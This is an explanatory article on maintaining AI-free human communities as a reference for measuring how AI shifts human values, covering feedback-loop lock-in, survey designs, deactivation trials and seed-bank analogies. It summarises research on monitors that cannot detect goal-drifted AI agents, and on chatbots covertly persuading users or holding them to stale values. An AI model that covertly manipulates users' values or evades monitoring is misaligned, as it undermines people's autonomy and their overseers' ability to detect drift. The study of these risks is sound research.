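# Keeping human communities independent of AI as a reference for human values

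## Why values shaped by AI may need an outside reference

A reference population is a group of people who stay largely free of the influence of artificial intelligence, so that researchers can compare their values with those of people who use it. Drug trials similarly include a control group of patients who do not take the drug, because those who do take it might have recovered anyway. People's values change without AI too, through wars, prices, new laws and new generations. If AI also changes them, a survey of AI users measures the combined effect and cannot separate AI's influence from the rest. Researchers want to know the counterfactual, the values that AI users would hold if AI had never reached them. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers would use a reference population as a stand-in.

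The concern is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a circularity in how developers build them.

### The loop between people and models

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of human writing, from which it learns opinions and habits of judgement as well as grammar. They then ask people to rate its answers, and train it further to give the preferred kinds of answer more often. Once people are using the model, their conversations with it can change their values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changed moral judgements in 53 participants about two weeks after short conversations, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift toward personal priorities among 200 American adults. Users also write posts and essays and rate the next model's answers, and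 developers train the next model on that writing and those ratings, so part of what it learns from people came from the earlier model.

Suppose a survey finds that most people agree with their AI assistants about what adult children owe their ageing parents. The results would look the same whether the developers had captured people's views well or people had adopted the assistants' views.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, for AI agents that may have drifted from their assigned goals. If two cases leave exactly the same internal record, and the agent has drifted in only one of them, then no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Their example is a bibliography, where a reference to an invented paper can look just like a reference to a real one,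 and only a search of the literature can show which is which. The result applies to a whole society only as an imperfect analogy, because societies keep many records, including some from before chatbots existed, so the ambiguity is rarely total. But it gets worse as the older records become less relevant to current questions.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people often could not notice that their values had shifted and object, because culture forms the preferences by which they judge culture. A person whose tastes and loyalties have changed does not feel a loss, because the new preferences feel like any others. This "reflexivity problem" is an argument rather than a measurement, and it probably overstates the case, since people do sometimes regret what a technology has done to them. Still, it gives a reason not to rely on complaints to reveal such shifts.

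Another option would be to track where each opinion came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a simulation. In each of three rounds, the researchers added one report derived from an AI and up to three simulated humans who merely relayed it, which increased the number of reports without adding evidence. Training models to consider where reports came from reduced the resulting drift and two related errors by 65 to 77 percent in Qwen models and by 79 to 91 percent in Phi models. These are large reductions, but the simulation supplied a record of each report's origins, which someone who has discussed euthanasia with a sister, a priest and a chatbot does not have.

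### When the loop locks a belief in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a small mathematical model of the loop. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs or values dominates and is very hard to change. In the model, one AI and N−1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, each of these N agents takes its own noisy measurement. Each agent holds a private belief, which is the average of its own measurements, and an aggregate belief, which combines the private belief with what it hears from others. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from all the people.

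Two weights govern the exchange. The AI gives each person's aggregate belief the weight λ1, and each person gives the AI's aggregate belief the weight λ2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Write p for the confidence an agent gets from its own measurements and q for its total confidence. Then, from one step to the next:

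- AI: new q = p + λ1 × (sum of all the people's q)
- Person: new q = p + λ2 × (the AI's q)

The error is in the plus signs. Each side adds the other's confidence as if it were independent evidence, although the AI's belief already includes the person's own. Substituting the second line into the first shows that after two steps the AI's old confidence returns to it multiplied by (N−1)λ1λ2. When this product is below 1, the returned confidence fades, the measurements outweigh it, and everyone's belief settles on the truth. When it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only linearly. New evidence soon counts for almost nothing, and the group settles on a false value with probability 1.

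The threshold for lock-in is low. With N = 101 there are 100 people, and the condition is 100 × λ1 × λ2 > 1. If the two weights are equal, each needs only to exceed 0.1, so both sides can discount each other almost tenfold and still end up locked in. At weights of 0.2, the product is 4. Qiu and colleagues add that larger groups do not automatically cross the threshold, since people tend to give each voice less weight as the number of voices rises.

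The error in the group's final belief could be small. It comes mainly from noise in the earliest measurements, which the echo amplifies before later measurements can correct it. The theorem guarantees only that the group does not reach the truth and that more evidence will not help.

If one person gives the AI no weight, λ2 is 0 for that person, the second term of the equation disappears, and q equals p. The corresponding term also disappears from the companion equation for the belief itself, leaving only the average of the person's own measurements. That average approaches the truth as measurements accumulate, whatever the other 99 people believe. The AI may still learn from this person, but it does not influence what they believe.

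One abstainer does little to protect the others, though. When trust varies between people, lock-in depends on whether a sum exceeds 1. Each person adds the weight the AI gives them times the weight they give the AI, so an abstainer adds zero. With 100 people and all weights at 0.11, the sum is 1.21, and 18 people would have to abstain to bring it below 1. With weights of 0.2, about 75 would. A small reference population can therefore reveal lock-in even when it is far too small to prevent it.

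An obvious objection to using this model for values is that the unknown number has a true value, while moral questions may have no true answer. Qiu and colleagues reply that, where there is no objective truth, a population may instead converge on harmful beliefs, and they give slavery and racism as examples. Their reply depends on some standard of harm. Without such a standard, we can still draw a more modest conclusion, that once the loop is running, agreement among a million people does not amount to a million separate judgements.

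### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues first simulated groups of 100 agents, all played by a small OpenAI model, that repeatedly consulted an "authority" summarising the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. Because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, the simulations illustrate the mechanism more than they test it.

The test on real people used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a separate website over a year. The researchers extracted millions of concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and selected the 2.5 percent most related to morality, politics or religion. They scored the diversity of concepts in users' messages from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

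The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some users may be learning to use a versatile tool for more varied purposes, which would work against lock-in. When they counted all concepts, however, diversity fell in both groups.

The results more consistently showed the trend bending downward when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes in the data. Other measures mostly agreed, though some results were weak and one pointed the other way. A further analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly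 missed significance (p = 0.07).

This is suggestive evidence at best. Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage and write that they do not know why the drops occurred. The concepts in a message to a chatbot reflect what people want help with, which is a loose guide to what they value. Everyone in WildChat used a chatbot, so we cannot tell from the data whether the same topics were narrowing everywhere, for instance because news coverage was narrowing.

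### Values that fall behind

A different model, from Google DeepMind, has no false consensus in it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study personal assistants that learn a user's values and then, by being agreeable and persuasive, hold the user to them. The model has three moving parts. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the environment, by which they mean the values that would serve people best under present conditions. E changes as a population ages, say, or as an economy industrialises. The other two follow these rules:

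- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user, w is how fast people learn from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture.

Suppose E moves at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at that speed too, each trailing by a fixed distance. The second rule then reads v = λ(V − M), so the assistant trails its user by v/λ. Putting this into the first rule gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and rearranging gives the user's lag behind the environment:

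E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

For a person without AI, α is 0 and the lag shrinks to v/w. The default settings in the paper are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step. With these, an AI user lags by 0.08 and a person without AI by 0.04. In time, the AI user holds values that suited the world 40 steps ago, the other person values from 20 steps ago. (The formula leaves out random drift and social influence, which the full simulations include.)

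In this model, the values of people who avoid AI are ahead of those of AI users, because the assistant learned from its user's past values and keeps pulling the user back toward them. Readers might expect the reverse, with people who avoid AI preserving the values of an earlier decade.

The users have little chance of noticing, because they can perceive only the distance between themselves and their assistant. That distance is v/λ, or 0.02 at the default settings, and does not depend on α. When α rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the lag behind the environment triples to 0.24, but the visible gap stays at 0.02 and the assistant seems as well attuned as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. It is perhaps the best argument in the two models for looking outside the pair of user and assistant.

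The advantage of the person without AI is fragile. It depends partly on learning from the world as fast as everyone else. If news, advice and public services come to depend on AI, someone who refuses it may learn more slowly, and halving w to 0.025 raises that person's lag to 0.08, the same as the AI user's. The full model also pulls each person toward the average of their acquaintances, with a default strength of 0.05. For a single person without AI among AI users, this pull raises the lag from 0.04 to 0.06, which removes half of the difference that researchers hoped to measure.

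Comparing users with a reference group could also miss some of the effect. In an extension of the model, institutions follow the population's values, so users whose values change slowly also slow the environment. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, the environment moves at a third of the speed it would have under outside forces alone, compared with half in a society without AI. A reference group inside that society faces the same slowed environment, so comparing it with its neighbours would not reveal that everyone had been slowed.

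Being "ahead" may not be good. In the model, E is the right place to be, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not distinguish adaptive from harmful change. If society were drifting toward the erosion of human rights, the AI users' lag would be protective. A gap between the two groups is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which group should change.

### What an outside reference requires

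Researchers who study human ratings already use outside references on a small scale. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the AI-generated ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. But the judges also rated one unchanged, human-written idea in both waves, and its score rose by 0.44. When the researchers corrected for this drift, the gain disappeared. Ratings can also drift downward. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that people on Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, increasingly rejected answers from models that had not changed. It recommends keeping a set of fixed items in any such evaluation. It also recommends reporting current ratings next to the corrected ones, because some of the change may reflect real new needs.

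A fixed item can show that the judges' views have changed, but not why, or whether they would have changed without AI. Finding that out requires a reference that can also change, so the reference has to consist of people who go on living, arguing and responding to events.

Such a group has to meet three requirements, which follow from comparing its values with those of AI users. Let b be the values that AI users would have held without AI, and a the change that AI has made in them, so that their values are now b + a. The reference group's values are b + s + l, where s is any difference that would have existed anyway and l is AI influence that has reached the group. Subtracting the reference group's values from the users' values gives a − s − l, but the aim is to measure a alone.

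So the group must first have little AI influence, to keep l small. This includes indirect influence, which reaches non-users through other people, media and institutions. The group's insulation means the barriers against this indirect influence. Second, the group must resemble the wider population in everything but AI, to keep s small. Third, researchers must be able to observe the group's values, since otherwise they have nothing to subtract.

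It is hard to satisfy all three at once. People who live far enough apart to escape AI influence probably live differently in many other respects, and each visit by a survey team is a small breach in the insulation. Every candidate gives something up:

- Abstaining communities restrict technology for their own reasons, and some run the comparison already from their side: in Quartz's *The Amish can teach us how to take power back*, the researcher Jameson Wetmore remarks that "the Amish use us as an experiment" before they accept an invention.
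- A holdout population would consist of people whom researchers assign to go without AI, as in a drug trial.
- Institutions such as courts, examination boards and journals can keep AI out of particular tasks, which preserves a practice even where its members use AI at home.
- Deliberating bodies of randomly chosen citizens can discuss a question for a few days without AI.
- Stored records from before chatbots are beyond AI's reach, and can even be made to converse, as in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), where talking to a "1930-AI" weakened people's belief in a century of moral decline more than talking to a modern AI did.
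- Different AI models can check one another without any people going without AI, provided that the models do not share the same bias.

As of December 2026, no established programme appears to maintain any of these as a reference for human values. The nearest proposals have other aims. In 2023 the Irish news site The Journal published a manifesto for "AI-free sanctuaries", meant to protect people's mental integrity from manipulation. *Vision of a positive singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a future with separate spheres for groups at different technological levels, and cites the Amish and uncontacted tribes as existing examples.

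The most explicit proposal is *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, by the LessWrong user kh. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself, and AGI is AI with general abilities like a human's.) kh proposes that every living person keep the right to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned, except for whatever enforces the ban, and that nothing from the rest of the universe be able to affect that galaxy. kh also wants existing AI to have influenced people's thinking as little as possible before they choose, and ideally would put the choice to each person as they were before AGI. This condition comes close to the idea of a reference. But kh wants the galaxy so that human life can continue there on its own terms, and the plan includes no way for anyone outside to learn from it.

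## Designing the comparison between AI users and a reference population

Researchers first choose which values to follow and fix the survey questions. They survey both groups, then later ask the same people the same questions and compare how much each group's answers have changed. Comparing changes instead of the answers themselves eases one of the three requirements, that the reference group resemble the wider population in everything but AI.

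### Subtracting one change from another

A single survey leaves researchers with a − s − l: AI's effect on its users (a), less the groups' other differences (s) and any AI influence on the reference group (l). Suppose they also surveyed both groups before AI arrived. At that time the gap between the groups was just −s. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives

(a − s − l) − (−s) = a − l

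and s has gone. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It allows a reference group to start out very unlike everyone else, so long as the distance would have stayed the same without AI.

Take an index from 0 to 100 that records how strongly people believe adult children should house their ageing parents.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 60 | 70 | +10 |
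| Reference population | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| AI users, had there been no AI (estimate) | 60 | 64 | +4 |

The estimated effect of AI is 70 − 64, or 6 points. Looking only at the users would give an estimate of 10 points, and surveying both groups only at the end would show a gap of 16.

The 64 in the last row is the counterfactual. It assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. This assumption can easily fail. If rents rose steeply in the cities where most AI users live, more families there might have taken in a grandparent and come to approve of it. If that alone had added 7 points, AI's effect would be 3. Nobody can test the assumption for the period since AI arrived, but researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate before then. If the users had risen by 4 points in the years before AI and the reference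 population by only 2, the groups were already diverging, and carrying the extra 2 points forward would lower the estimate from 6 to 4. This correction assumes that the earlier divergence would have continued.

The estimated effect also depends on whether change is measured in points or percent. The reference population rose from 50 to 54, which is 4 points or 8 percent. The users rose from 60 to 70. If they would have risen by 4 points without AI, they would have reached 64, and the effect is 6 points. If they would have risen by 8 percent, they would have reached 64.8, and the effect is 5.2 points. Near the ends of the scale, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same number of points can become impossible, since a group at 97 out of 100 cannot rise by 4.

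It is mostly too late to measure people's values before they start using AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A baseline survey in 2026 would include many users whose values AI may already have changed, so the comparison would measure only the effect of further use. Surveys from before 2022 can partly replace the missing baseline if they included the right questions.

### Television as a precedent

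The arrival of television gave researchers a similar chance, and some took it in time. In *The Impact of Television* (1986), the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and colleagues describe a small Canadian town, which they called Notel, where the terrain kept out television signals until 1973. They compared it with Unitel, a similar town with one channel, and Multitel, which also received the American networks, studying all three just before television reached Notel and again two years later. Among 45 young children observed at play, physical aggression rose sharply in Notel and did not change significantly in the other towns. Notel's children also came to hold more stereotyped views of what boys and girls should do.

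The comparison towns in this study already had television. Difference-in-differences still works in that case, because it requires only that one group's exposure changes while another's does not. A community that is just now adopting AI could therefore be as informative as one that never adopts it. The study's weakness is that Notel is a single town, so anything else that happened there between 1973 and 1975, such as a new headteacher or a mill closing, would look like an effect of television.

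Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) covered more places. It used three annual surveys of women in 180 Indian villages, from 2001 to 2003, during which cable television first reached 21 of the villages. After cable arrived, women there named fewer situations in which a husband could acceptably beat his wife, and fewer said they wanted their next child to be a son. Some of these changes were about as large as the difference associated with five years of schooling. Jensen and Oster also checked earlier trends and found no sign that the villages about to receive cable had already been changing faster. Coincidence is a less likely explanation here than in a study of one town, because it would have to occur in many villages at once, just when cable arrived.

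The two studies use much the same arithmetic, but most readers will judge their results in opposite ways. Notel's children seem to have been better off before the new medium arrived, whereas the women in the villages seem to have moved toward better views. Neither judgment follows from the subtraction. Likewise, in the example about ageing parents, we can estimate that AI moved people 6 points, from 64 to 70, without knowing which number is better.

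*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a partial way to judge such a shift by comparing it with the results of deliberative polls, in which organisers give ordinary citizens balanced information and time to discuss it, then record how their opinions change. Across 12 topics, conversations with language models shifted people's beliefs in similar ways to these polls. If AI users drifted in the same direction as deliberating citizens, that would be some reason to worry less, though it would persuade only people who already trust deliberation.

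### Paying people to stay away

Jensen and Oster did not choose which villages got cable. When researchers can assign people at random, parallel trends becomes much easier to believe, because the groups differ at the start only by chance. Social media has supplied the main examples. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had randomly chosen Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. About 2,900 people took part. Those who left knew less about the news, felt somewhat better, and became less polarised on political issues, by about 0.10 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On an index where it is 20 points, 0.10 would be 2 points.)

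Four years later, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported a far larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Asking both groups to stay off reduces the risk that people drop out of one group more than the other or give the answers they think the researchers want. The effect on issue polarisation was close to zero, and the data ruled out anything larger than 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a presidential election may have saturated people with politics from other sources, or that the result differed because the new study asked about a different set of issues. Under either explanation, the 2018 result depended on the year of the study or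 the questions it asked.

Other trials also point to small effects. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third produced no measurable change on eight measures of attitude. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools its own French trial with earlier ones and estimates that deactivating Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. Anyone planning a holdout population for AI should probably expect effects of roughly this size over a few weeks.

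The closest precedent for AI itself is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device. The researchers compared changes from baseline, as in the example above. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group met more people in person. The trial did not measure values or political attitudes.

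It does show that a holdout is feasible and how one might go wrong. In the two-week group, 81 percent of those who finished complied fully. But 86 percent of that group completed the final survey, against 74 percent of the control group, perhaps because the two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake and the control group less than $6. Uneven dropout can bring back differences between the groups that random assignment removed. The sample also contained only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, so the result may not hold for those who would refuse.

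Values pose a deeper difficulty, because taking AI away from users shows what happens when they stop using it, which may differ a good deal from what would have happened if they had never started. If two years of conversations have changed someone's mind about euthanasia, a fortnight without a chatbot will probably not change it back. A trial like this one therefore measures the influence that fades quickly and misses the lasting influence that a reference population is meant to reveal. Zhao and colleagues note that experiments on new adopters are becoming harder as non-users grow scarce. A holdout study meant to detect lasting changes would have to run for years or recruit people who have hardly used AI yet.

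In the 2020 trial, about a quarter of the time people had spent on Facebook went to other social and news apps, so the estimate combines the effect of losing Facebook with the effects of whatever replaced it. Participants also still lived in a country full of Facebook users, so the trial could not measure how Facebook affects people through its effects on everyone else. An AI holdout could not measure the equivalent effects of AI either.

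### Trials that hand out the chatbot

Researchers can also study the question by giving people AI. An early example is *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Participants exposed to generative AI expressed greater support for progressive social policy afterwards.

The most useful trial for planning a comparison is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified version of the chatbot. A third used the unmodified version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved attitudes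 by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The study concludes that survey experiments, in which researchers make people sit through an argument, probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots cannot force that on their users. The study is fairly good evidence against large, rapid shifts on a single policy, but weaker evidence about slow change across many topics. If an effect of 1 point every eight weeks accumulated, it would reach 6.5 points in a year, about the size of the effect in the worked example, but nobody has shown that such effects accumulate. Some decay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later.

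These designs also compare one kind of AI use with another, so they cannot reveal an influence that all the kinds share, which a reference population should detect. Everyone in the trial by Velez and colleagues had a chatbot, so the result isolates covert persuasion and not the influence of chatbots in general. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the comparison group read considerations that AI models had written. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial of repeated conversations with about 2,000 people, in which the researchers randomly varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user and recorded support for policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Varying the dose is attractive because nobody has to give up AI, but it cannot reveal an influence that is the same at every dose.

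### How many people it takes

The smaller the effect, the more people researchers need to tell it from chance. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists (80 percent power).

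On an index with a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,270 people per group. The 6-point difference in the worked example takes about 175 per group, and a 21-point difference takes only 15. Sample size depends on the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

These figures do not apply directly to the covert and open persuasion described above, because the 1 and 21 points there are percentages of people answering yes, not points on an index. Detecting the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,600 people per group, and detecting the open effect of 0.36 would take about 120. By the same formula, a trial with roughly a thousand people per group can reliably detect effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or larger. The covert effect is therefore small, but its exact size is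 very uncertain.

Measuring the same people twice can reduce the number of people needed. If r is the correlation between their answers on the two occasions, comparing changes in answers multiplies that number by 2(1 − r). With stable answers, say r = 0.8, it falls from 6,270 to about 2,510. At r = 0.5 it stays the same, and below that it rises because the changes are noisier than the answers themselves.

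Sampling people by community raises the required number of people again, by much more than it had fallen. The formula assumes that each person's values change independently, but people in the same village share a school, a preacher and bad harvests, so their values tend to change together. If 5 percent of the variation in how people's values change lies between communities, and researchers survey 100 people in each, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, from the original 6,270 to about 37,300 people in 373 communities.

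However many residents take part, a single community provides no more information than 1/0.05, or 20, independent people. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing one such community with one ordinary town could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. For the same budget, a reference population made of many small, unconnected groups would therefore be far more informative than a single large one.

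### What to ask

The obvious instrument is the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) describes its seventh wave as covering some 90,000 people in 66 countries, with about 290 questions. Ten of these place each person on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Most of the fieldwork for that wave took place between 2017 and 2022, so it gives many countries a baseline from before ChatGPT. But each wave uses a new sample, so researchers cannot follow individuals, and a national sample will contain very few members of any abstaining community.

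Answers to questions like these are also hard to compare across cultures. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) concluded that the survey's value scales work the same way only in a small set of rich democracies. One reason, which Steven Heine and colleagues (2002) identified, is that people rate themselves against those around them. Someone who answers "somewhat religious" in a devout village may attend services more often than someone who answers "very religious" in a secular city. Difference-in-differences removes such a discrepancy if it stays constant. But if AI use gradually changes what a whole population regards as normal, people may keep giving the same answers while their values change, and the survey will miss the change. This problem affects questions about concrete cases less than questions about how religious or tolerant someone is.

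*Deflecting the Value Compass* used a different questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, with 57 items covering 19 values. It scores how important each value is to a person relative to the others, which helps when one group tends to rate everything higher. The shift the paper found had largely vanished by the next task, and the paper cites evidence that asking people about their values can itself change their answers. Both groups should therefore answer equally often, and some time after their last conversation with a chatbot.

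Moral scenarios are more concrete. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants judged cases such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, and rated on nine-point scales how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved. The chatbot shifted the ratings of immorality, but its effects on punishment were weak and inconsistent, so a researcher who asked only about punishment might have missed the change. The promotion scenario may also measure different things in different cultures, since people who regard helping family as a duty may see the act as partly virtuous.

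The chatbot in that experiment also pushed strict participants toward leniency and lenient ones toward strictness. Immediately afterwards, the average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 7.1 where it argued for leniency and risen from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness. These shifts partly cancel in an average over everyone. If AI makes people more alike without changing the average, comparing averages will miss the effect, so researchers should apply the same subtraction to the spread of answers.

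A comparison that used two or three instruments would be harder to dismiss, because no single instrument is good enough alone. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, and points out that studies of attitudes alone are a poor guide if effects on attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. But behaviour needs interpreting too. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide some money, and both players get nothing if the other refuses. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it, so refusing was prudent, though it could look like spite or confusion to an outsider.

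Simulated people cannot yet replace any of this. Atif and colleagues gave language models about 1,200 personas based on World Values Survey respondents, and more than half failed from the start to express their assigned values.

The models' own answers could still be useful. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes regularly putting questions from the survey to AI systems and comparing their answers with those of people in different countries. This measures how far AI differs from people, not how much it influences them, but it would give researchers a prediction to test. If AI users move toward the models' answers on the questions where the two differ most, and the reference population does not, then rising rents or a change of government becomes a much less plausible explanation for the shift.

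## Stored records and living communities, on the model of seed banks and refuges

Researchers can store a record of people's values from before chatbots, or they can maintain a community in which those values keep developing. In the example about ageing parents, the record is the survey that gave AI users a starting score of 60. Researchers can't use that survey to estimate the 4 points by which those users' opinion would have moved without AI, so that estimate has to come from a living community.

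Conservation biologists store seeds in cold rooms far from where the plants grow (*ex situ* conservation) and also protect plants where they already live (*in situ*). Yves Vigouroux and colleagues (2011) needed both methods to study pearl millet in Niger. They grew seeds collected in 1976 alongside seeds collected from the same villages in 2003, after decades that included severe droughts. The newer plants were smaller and had a shorter life cycle. The researchers could measure how the millet in the fields had adapted only because they could compare it with stored millet that had not.

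### How a seed bank works

Most food crops produce seeds that survive drying and freezing, in some species for hundreds of years, according to FAO, the United Nations food agency. A small proportion of species produce seeds that germinate poorly or not at all after such storage, so a seed bank cannot preserve every species.

Even good seeds die eventually, and dead seeds look much like live ones, so staff sow a few at intervals to check. CGKB's *Quality testing*, a guide for people who run seed collections, recommends that more than 85 percent of a crop's seeds germinate when they first go into storage. Staff should then estimate how long the rate will take to fall to 85 percent and retest after a third of that time. If they expect it to take 60 years, they test every 20. Once the rate is too low, they sow some of the remaining seeds and harvest fresh ones. Regrowing takes land and labour,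 and it can change the stock, because plants that suit the research station leave more seeds. Some curators therefore wait longer. ECPGR's *Maize Crop specific standards* (2025) sets the threshold for maize at 80 percent, partly because fungi lower germination in humid places and staff cannot regrow too many samples every year.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, stores backup seed samples for other seed banks. In October 2026, it held more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 seed banks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

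The vault's main test so far came from Syria. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 141,000 samples near Aleppo, many of them traditional varieties of wheat, barley and lentils. By its own count, ICARDA sent 116,476 samples to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014. Its staff kept shipping seeds for almost three years after the war began, and sent nearly 14,000 more samples to Turkey. The last staff members left the site later in 2014.

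In September 2015, ICARDA withdrew 128 crates containing about 38,000 seed samples from the Svalbard vault, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015). It was the first withdrawal by any seed bank. ICARDA withdrew about 54,000 more samples in 2017 and the last 24,000 in 2019, and sowed them in Lebanon and Morocco. The seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). By September 2020, ICARDA had regrown everything it had withdrawn and sent about 81,000 fresh samples to Svalbard.

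The rescue depended on copies in another country, which staff had made before they lost access to the originals, and on people with the fields and knowledge to grow the plants. Even so, it took five years. A record of values needs similar provisions. The most urgent is to take the sample in time, and researchers could still do this year in towns, professions and age groups where few people use AI.

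### Refuges in which a population keeps changing

During the last ice age, oaks and many other European trees survived in parts of Spain, Italy and the Balkans, and spread north again when the ice retreated. Biologists call such places refugia. Over thousands of years the separated populations became genetically different, and each held only some of its species' genetic variety. Rémy Petit and colleagues (2003) compared 22 European trees and shrubs and found the most diverse populations north of the refugia, where trees descended from different refugia had mixed.

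A single surviving community would likewise preserve one variant of what people used to value, and that variant would change as the community's values drifted. Several unconnected communities would preserve more variants, which adds to the statistical case for many small groups.

Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes them poisonous to certain caterpillars. A few caterpillars are resistant, and if only those survive and breed, the crop soon stops working. Regulators therefore require growers to plant a refuge of ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects can live.

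The arithmetic is simple if resistance takes two copies of a gene variant, one from each parent. Let q be the variant's share of the gene pool and f the share of caterpillars that feed on ordinary plants. After one generation,

new q = (q² + f × q(1 − q)) / (q² + f(1 − q²))

Suppose that q starts at 1 in 1,000, which makes one insect in a million resistant. With no refuge, f is 0 and the new q is 1, so every insect in the next generation is resistant. With a refuge of 20 percent, the rare resistant survivor almost certainly mates with a susceptible insect from the refuge. Their offspring carry one copy and die on the Bt crop. The variant then takes about 250 generations to reach half of the gene pool, compared with only about 50 for a refuge of 5 percent. If a tenth of the insects with one copy instead survive on the crop, resistance takes over in fewer than 20 generations, even with the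 larger refuge.

For early Bt maize in the American Corn Belt, regulators required growers to plant a refuge of at least 20 percent ordinary maize within half a mile of the Bt field, so that moths from the refuge could reach the Bt field and mate there. For some later varieties with more than one toxin, regulators accepted 5 percent and let companies mix the ordinary seed into the bag, so growers could no longer skip planting the refuge.

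India's rules called for a refuge of 20 percent or five border rows around Bt cotton, and companies supplied ordinary seed with each packet, but few farmers planted it. The pink bollworm, whose caterpillars eat cotton, was resistant to the first toxin in parts of western India by 2010 and to cotton with two toxins about five years later. In Arizona, where most growers planted refuges, the same insect remained susceptible for a decade, and the United States later eradicated it with the help of sterile moths. India's long growing season probably also contributed to the difference. In China's Yangtze valley, many farmers bought cheap second-generation hybrid seed, and about a quarter of the plants lacked the toxin. These plants served as an accidental refuge, and resistance there declined.

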